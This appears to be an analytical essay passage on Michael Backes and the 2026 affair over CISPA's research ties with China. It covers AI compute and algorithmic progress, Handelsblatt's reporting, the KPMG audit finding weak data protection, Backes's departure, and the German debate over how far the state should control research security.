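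Research on language models partly supports Backes. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study with the research group Epoch AI, estimated that better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, developers could match a two-year-old model with about an eighth of the computing.

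Better methods matter even more because extra computing power brings smaller and smaller gains. Developers track pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Under the standard scaling laws, loss falls as a power of the computing used. In 2020 OpenAI researchers found an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the computing lowers the loss by only about 11%, and lowering it by another 11% takes ten times as much again. Progress therefore slows unless spending grows ever faster or methods improve.

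So Backes is right that concepts matter a great deal. But Ho and colleagues also found that growth in computing power contributed even more than better methods over the same years. Large laboratories developed many of those methods, and a university group with a new idea for training large models can't easily test whether it works at full scale.

His argument is stronger for cybersecurity than for large models. A few people with ordinary computers can design a new protocol or find a flaw in an old one. The decentralised contact-tracing design that CISPA supported in 2020, for example, could be shown to work without a data centre. If Europe can't match American spending, it makes sense to put research money where good ideas are cheap to test.

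People who put adoption first would question whether Europe needs to race to build its own AI models. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained most from technologies with many uses by spreading them through the whole economy, whoever invented them. One of his cases is the rise of the US before the First World War, when Germany led in much of the relevant science. Marnau holds a similar but narrower view, that using existing security technology matters more than building European rivals to foreign products. If Ding is right, a programme that helps thousands of German firms use AI well could bring much of the growth Backes wants, even if the models come from California.

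But it wouldn't give Europe control over those models, and a foreign government could still cut off access. So the argument Backes made to Merz about sovereignty is stronger than the one about growth in his article. The sovereignty argument also makes the missing computers a more serious problem, because a European model that runs only in American data centres would leave Europe nearly as dependent as before.

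## Open research and the dispute over CISPA's links with China

In early February 2026 CISPA and the Munich Security Conference signed a memorandum of understanding, which CISPA (2026) announced later that month. In the announcement, Backes called digital security "a core component of modern security architectures" and welcomed the chance to bring research into the policy debate. So he wanted a research centre to advise political decision-makers, as well as publish papers and help found companies. The description of this role as a "bridge between excellent research and political practice" comes from the unsigned part of the release, which names no specific project.

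Governments do need such advice. A minister deciding whether a foreign company may supply parts for the mobile network, for example, needs someone to explain what a hidden flaw in those parts could do. But the more a laboratory's results matter to security policy, the more foreign governments will want them, and the more reason the state funding the laboratory has to ask who else sees them. Four months later, German politicians were asking that question about CISPA and China.

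### What Handelsblatt reported

The business newspaper Handelsblatt published its investigation on 18 June 2026. The investigation covered joint research, joint publications and guest stays that connected CISPA with Chinese institutions and might matter for security, according to *Forschungssicherheit in Deutschland* (Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, 2026), a list of questions that Green members of the Bundestag put to the government. Handelsblatt wrote of partners linked to military circles and of universities that may be on US sanctions lists, according to osna.fm's *German Research Ministry Demands Investigation into Cispa's Alleged Ties to China*. *Sind sicherheitsrelevante Daten am CISPA nach China abgeflossen?* (2026), a report by the public radio broadcaster Deutschlandfunk, also mentions alleged ties to Chinese universities close to the military.

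Handelsblatt also looked at the centre's staff. Löw (2026) reports in *Prüfbericht wirft IT-Forschungszentrum Cispa Mängel vor* that 18 of the 19 members of a group working on IT security, privacy and AI were of Chinese origin, and that another group, on machine learning and privacy, consisted entirely of Chinese scientists. Asar and colleagues identify the group of 19 as Backes's own. Handelsblatt pointed out that Chinese law has required citizens since 2017 to cooperate with the intelligence services if necessary.

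A researcher's origin is not evidence that they passed anything on, and some people "of Chinese origin" may not be Chinese citizens. But the law adds to the pressure that the Chinese state can put on someone who has parents in China or hopes to work there again. A research centre can protect both itself and such people by not giving them access to secrets they don't need.

The figures do suggest something about recruitment. If half of all suitable applicants were Chinese and the group picked each member independently, the chance that at least 18 of its 19 members would be Chinese would be 20 in 2^19, or about 1 in 26,000. Even if four in five applicants were Chinese, it would be only about 8%. The most likely explanation is that the group hired people whom former students or colleagues recommended, as professors often do. But that would mean the group relied heavily on contacts in one country,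 and Asar and colleagues reasonably asked what selection procedure had led to this.

They also asked whether money from Chinese state programmes had reached CISPA, and how many of its researchers had grants from the China Scholarship Council, a state body whose statutes require loyalty to the state. They asked whether anyone had checked sensitive joint papers against export law before publication. These papers deal with manipulating AI models, backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and flaws in firmware, the software built into a device.

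Anyone can read a published paper, so a Chinese army laboratory learns the same from its text whether or not one of the authors works in China. But a research partner usually also sees the results months earlier, has the programs that produced them and knows which attempts failed. Saying that the research was going to be public anyway is therefore only a partial answer.

### The review and what preceded it

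The research ministry promised a swift clarification, according to *Forschungsministerium verlangt Aufklärung von Cispa* (2026). On 22 June, CISPA's shareholders (the federal government and Saarland) commissioned an external review and temporarily released Backes from his operational duties, a step that CISPA said he supported. CISPA said that the shareholders wanted to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, and that the release was revocable and did not affect his appointment.

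That reason is convincing by itself, because auditors can hardly examine a centre properly while the head of one of the groups in question is in charge of the staff who supply the records. So the release doesn't show that the shareholders already thought he had done something wrong. The centre's cooperation with China was also suspended that day, according to Asar and colleagues.

Asar and colleagues infer from one of the ministry's answers in parliament that security agencies had told it in 2023 about continuing concerns over CISPA. The ministry then reportedly asked for a research security strategy, but CISPA first presented one to its supervisory board on 10 June 2026, eight days before the Handelsblatt story. On 2 June, with the concerns still unresolved, the ministry had publicly raised the prospect of a permanent funding increase of about 45 million euros a year. The Greens are in opposition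 and have an interest in embarrassing the government, but if their dates are right, neither the ministry nor CISPA treated the problem as urgent before the Handelsblatt story.

The accounting firm KPMG sent a forensic team to find out to what extent information had flowed from CISPA to China, according to a government answer reported in the Bundestag's *Sonderprüfung zu Vorgängen am CISPA Helmholtz-Zentrum* (2026). In June, CISPA had described the subject more mildly, as allegations about the "international integration" of its research. The Green MPs wanted to know whether the team would also examine the ministry's supervision of the centre. In mid-September, the government was still declining to give details so as not to prejudge the result, according to the Bundestag's *Kein neuer Stand zum möglichen Wissensabfluss im Fall CISPA* (2026).

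### What the auditors found

KPMG presented its 400-page report on 22 September, and the federal research minister, Dorothee Bär, informed the Bundestag's research committee. Löw reports that the auditors could not answer the main question, whether security-relevant findings had leaked, because the data available at CISPA allowed no firm conclusion. But what they learned about access to the research network showed that a leak had been possible at any time.

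The auditors also concluded that CISPA had protected data and trade secrets inadequately, and had cooperated and published with "risky" people and institutions from China. *CISPA entfacht Debatte über Forschungssicherheit* (Henschel, Soldato and Dreyer, 2026) adds that they found failings in research security and management. It quotes the science journalist Jan-Martin Wiarda, who reported that the centre's organisation and precautions were "in no way" adequate to stop people passing trade secrets abroad without permission.

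Bär told the committee that, figuratively speaking, the centre's doors had stood wide open. This fits the finding about access, but a listener could easily infer that somebody had taken something, which the auditors did not establish.

The lack of proof isn't very reassuring either. Finding nothing suspicious would make a leak much less likely if the network kept complete records of who opened which files, but with poor records, investigators would probably find nothing whether or not there was a leak. The audit therefore barely changes the likelihood of a leak, though it gives good reason to think that CISPA was badly protected.

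Löw and Henschel and colleagues describe failings of the centre and its management, not of Backes personally. As chairman he shared responsibility for how the centre worked, but he had a fellow managing director, and the published findings don't show who decided what. The full report might show this, but Bär said a legal review had made it necessary to classify it. So the public knows the findings mainly through a minister whose own ministry helped to supervise the centre. Ronzheimer (2026) reported in *Maulkorb für Forschungspolitiker* that the research committee discussed the affair again on 7 October, also in secret, and that the opposition criticised this.

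There can be good reasons to keep such a report secret, since its details could help the next intruder exploit any weaknesses the centre has not yet fixed. But the secrecy makes it hard for Backes to defend himself point by point, and outsiders cannot check whether the minister's summary is fair.

### His departure and his reply

The Rhein-Zeitung reported Backes's departure on 24 September, two days after KPMG presented its findings. He left by mutual agreement, but the timing suggests that the two events were connected. He came closest to explaining his departure in a LinkedIn post, where, according to Henschel and colleagues, he wrote that there were different ideas of how research works. He probably meant that he and the shareholders disagreed about how to run an international research centre.

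In the same post he suggested that perhaps somebody should explain to the public what science is for. He wrote that its primary goal is the exchange of information within deliberate scientific cooperation, and he called this exchange "a feature", not a bug or a breach. He was evidently playing on the programmers' joke "It's not a bug, it's a feature", though his exact words may have been slightly different because Henschel and colleagues printed the passage in their own German translation.

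The post is his clearest known statement on open research. It appeared under his own name around the time he left, so a press office probably did not draft it. As of early December 2026, he is not known to have said anything more about the affair.

### Chosen partners and open doors

Backes has a good answer to anyone who regards all transfer of knowledge to Chinese colleagues as a leak. Joint research requires each group to tell the other what it tried and what happened, for instance when they study how to train an AI model on patients' data without exposing the patients. China also has many of the world's best machine learning researchers, and a European centre that avoids all of them will learn some things late.

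His answer is weaker on the choice of partners. The auditors' published criticism concerns cooperation with risky people and institutions, and a centre can choose a bad partner deliberately. A deliberate exchange can also be illegal. EU export rules require a licence to send certain dual-use technology out of the Union, even by email, although they exempt basic research and anything already public. His general statement about the purpose of science can't settle whether a particular exchange broke these rules, because that depends on what the partners shared and with whom.

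The European Commission adopted binding rules only in December 2025 to restrict or exclude institutions based in China in several parts of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, according to the Bundesregierung's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026). It would be unfair to Backes to judge a project that looked normal in 2019 only by these later rules, even if it may look reckless now. This defence is less convincing for the years after 2023, if the ministry did ask CISPA for a security strategy then.

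The reply doesn't address the finding about unprotected confidential material, because Backes defended cooperation that people enter into deliberately. Suppose a doctoral student at CISPA finds a flaw in a widely used router. Researchers usually tell the maker first and keep the flaw secret until it is repaired, often for up to 90 days. The student might decide, wisely or not, to tell a partner abroad as part of a joint project, but if a guest in another group can open the student's folder because nobody restricted access, nobody has decided to share anything. The same is true of a company's trade secrets, which the company entrusted to CISPA and not to everyone who could get into CISPA's network.

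He could reply that most of what a research centre produces is meant for publication, so restricting access to it would take time and protect little. That may well be true of most files at CISPA, but it doesn't justify leaving the rest unprotected, and a cybersecurity centre has more sensitive files than most research centres.

The finding about the network also suggests that his own centre had trouble following a principle he recommended to governments. The contact-tracing letter he signed in 2020 rejected systems that are safe only in trustworthy hands, and a network from which sensitive knowledge could leak at any time is safe only if everyone with access is honest. This doesn't make his general argument wrong, and it isn't clear how far he was personally involved in the network's design.

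### How much control the state should have

Alicia Hennig, a China specialist at a Swedish think tank, sees a problem that extends beyond CISPA. In an interview that Henschel and colleagues quote, she describes a certain inertia in dealing with geopolitical risks, especially in academia, where "open science" still prevails. Her description fits CISPA well, since three years apparently passed between the warnings and its strategy.

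Her remark about open science applies less well to Backes. Open science normally means making results available to everybody, while he defended exchange between partners who have chosen each other, which can be quite closed to outsiders. The interview, in the Institute for Security and Development Policy's *What Does the CISPA Case Tell Us About Research Security and Cooperation* (2026), also does not treat openness as a mistake. Its introduction says that international partnerships have contributed significantly to scientific progress and raises the question of how Europe can strengthen security while keeping meaningful exchange.

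Bär concludes that German science urgently needs more professional research security, above all where technology is dual use. In practice, trained staff rather than busy professors would check a partner's background, apply for export licences and decide who may open which files. CISPA had started to build such checks by 2024, but evidently not fast enough. The federal government spent about 1.7 million euros on the audit, according to *Bund zahlt 1,7 Millionen Euro für Cispa-Sonderprüfung* (2026), which would probably have paid around twenty such people for a year. Smaller institutes can't afford many specialists, so sharing them makes sense. A national platform for research security is due to be fully operational from January 2027, according to a Bundestag paper.

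The shareholders are also reorganising CISPA. Löw reports that Bär announced her ministry would itself again represent the federal government on the supervisory board. Henschel and colleagues cite the journalist Markus Weißkopf, who says that power at CISPA is shifting from the management to the shareholders, and so to politicians. He expects the case to affect every research institution in Germany.

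Wiarda fears that the government could go too far. An unpublished ten-point plan for strengthening research security has been circulating since the affair. He considers the current version an attack on the institutional autonomy of research organisations and thinks it calls the traditional relationship between the state and science into question. His criticism carries weight because he also reported the auditors' harsh findings about CISPA in full.

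According to Wiarda, the plan also contradicts the recommendations that the Wissenschaftsrat, Germany's main advisory council on science policy, made in May 2025. The German government's *Maßnahmen zur Forschungssicherheit und zum Aufbau einer nationalen Plattform für Forschungssicherheit* (2025) notes that the council's paper also covers unwanted outflows of knowledge. In February 2026, the unsigned foreword to CISPA's yearbook had warned of political interference in the autonomy of research institutions, but described it as happening in other countries.

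A research centre can fix much of what the auditors criticised while its scientists, not politicians, still choose its partners. It can restrict access to its network, keep proper records and check sanctions lists. The choice is harder when a partner is legal but risky, such as a talented group at a university that also works for the Chinese army. Scientists can better judge what such a group could contribute, but security agencies know more about what it might pass on. Backes's post suggests that he would leave the decision to the scientists, but under CISPA's new structure the shareholders will probably have more say in it.
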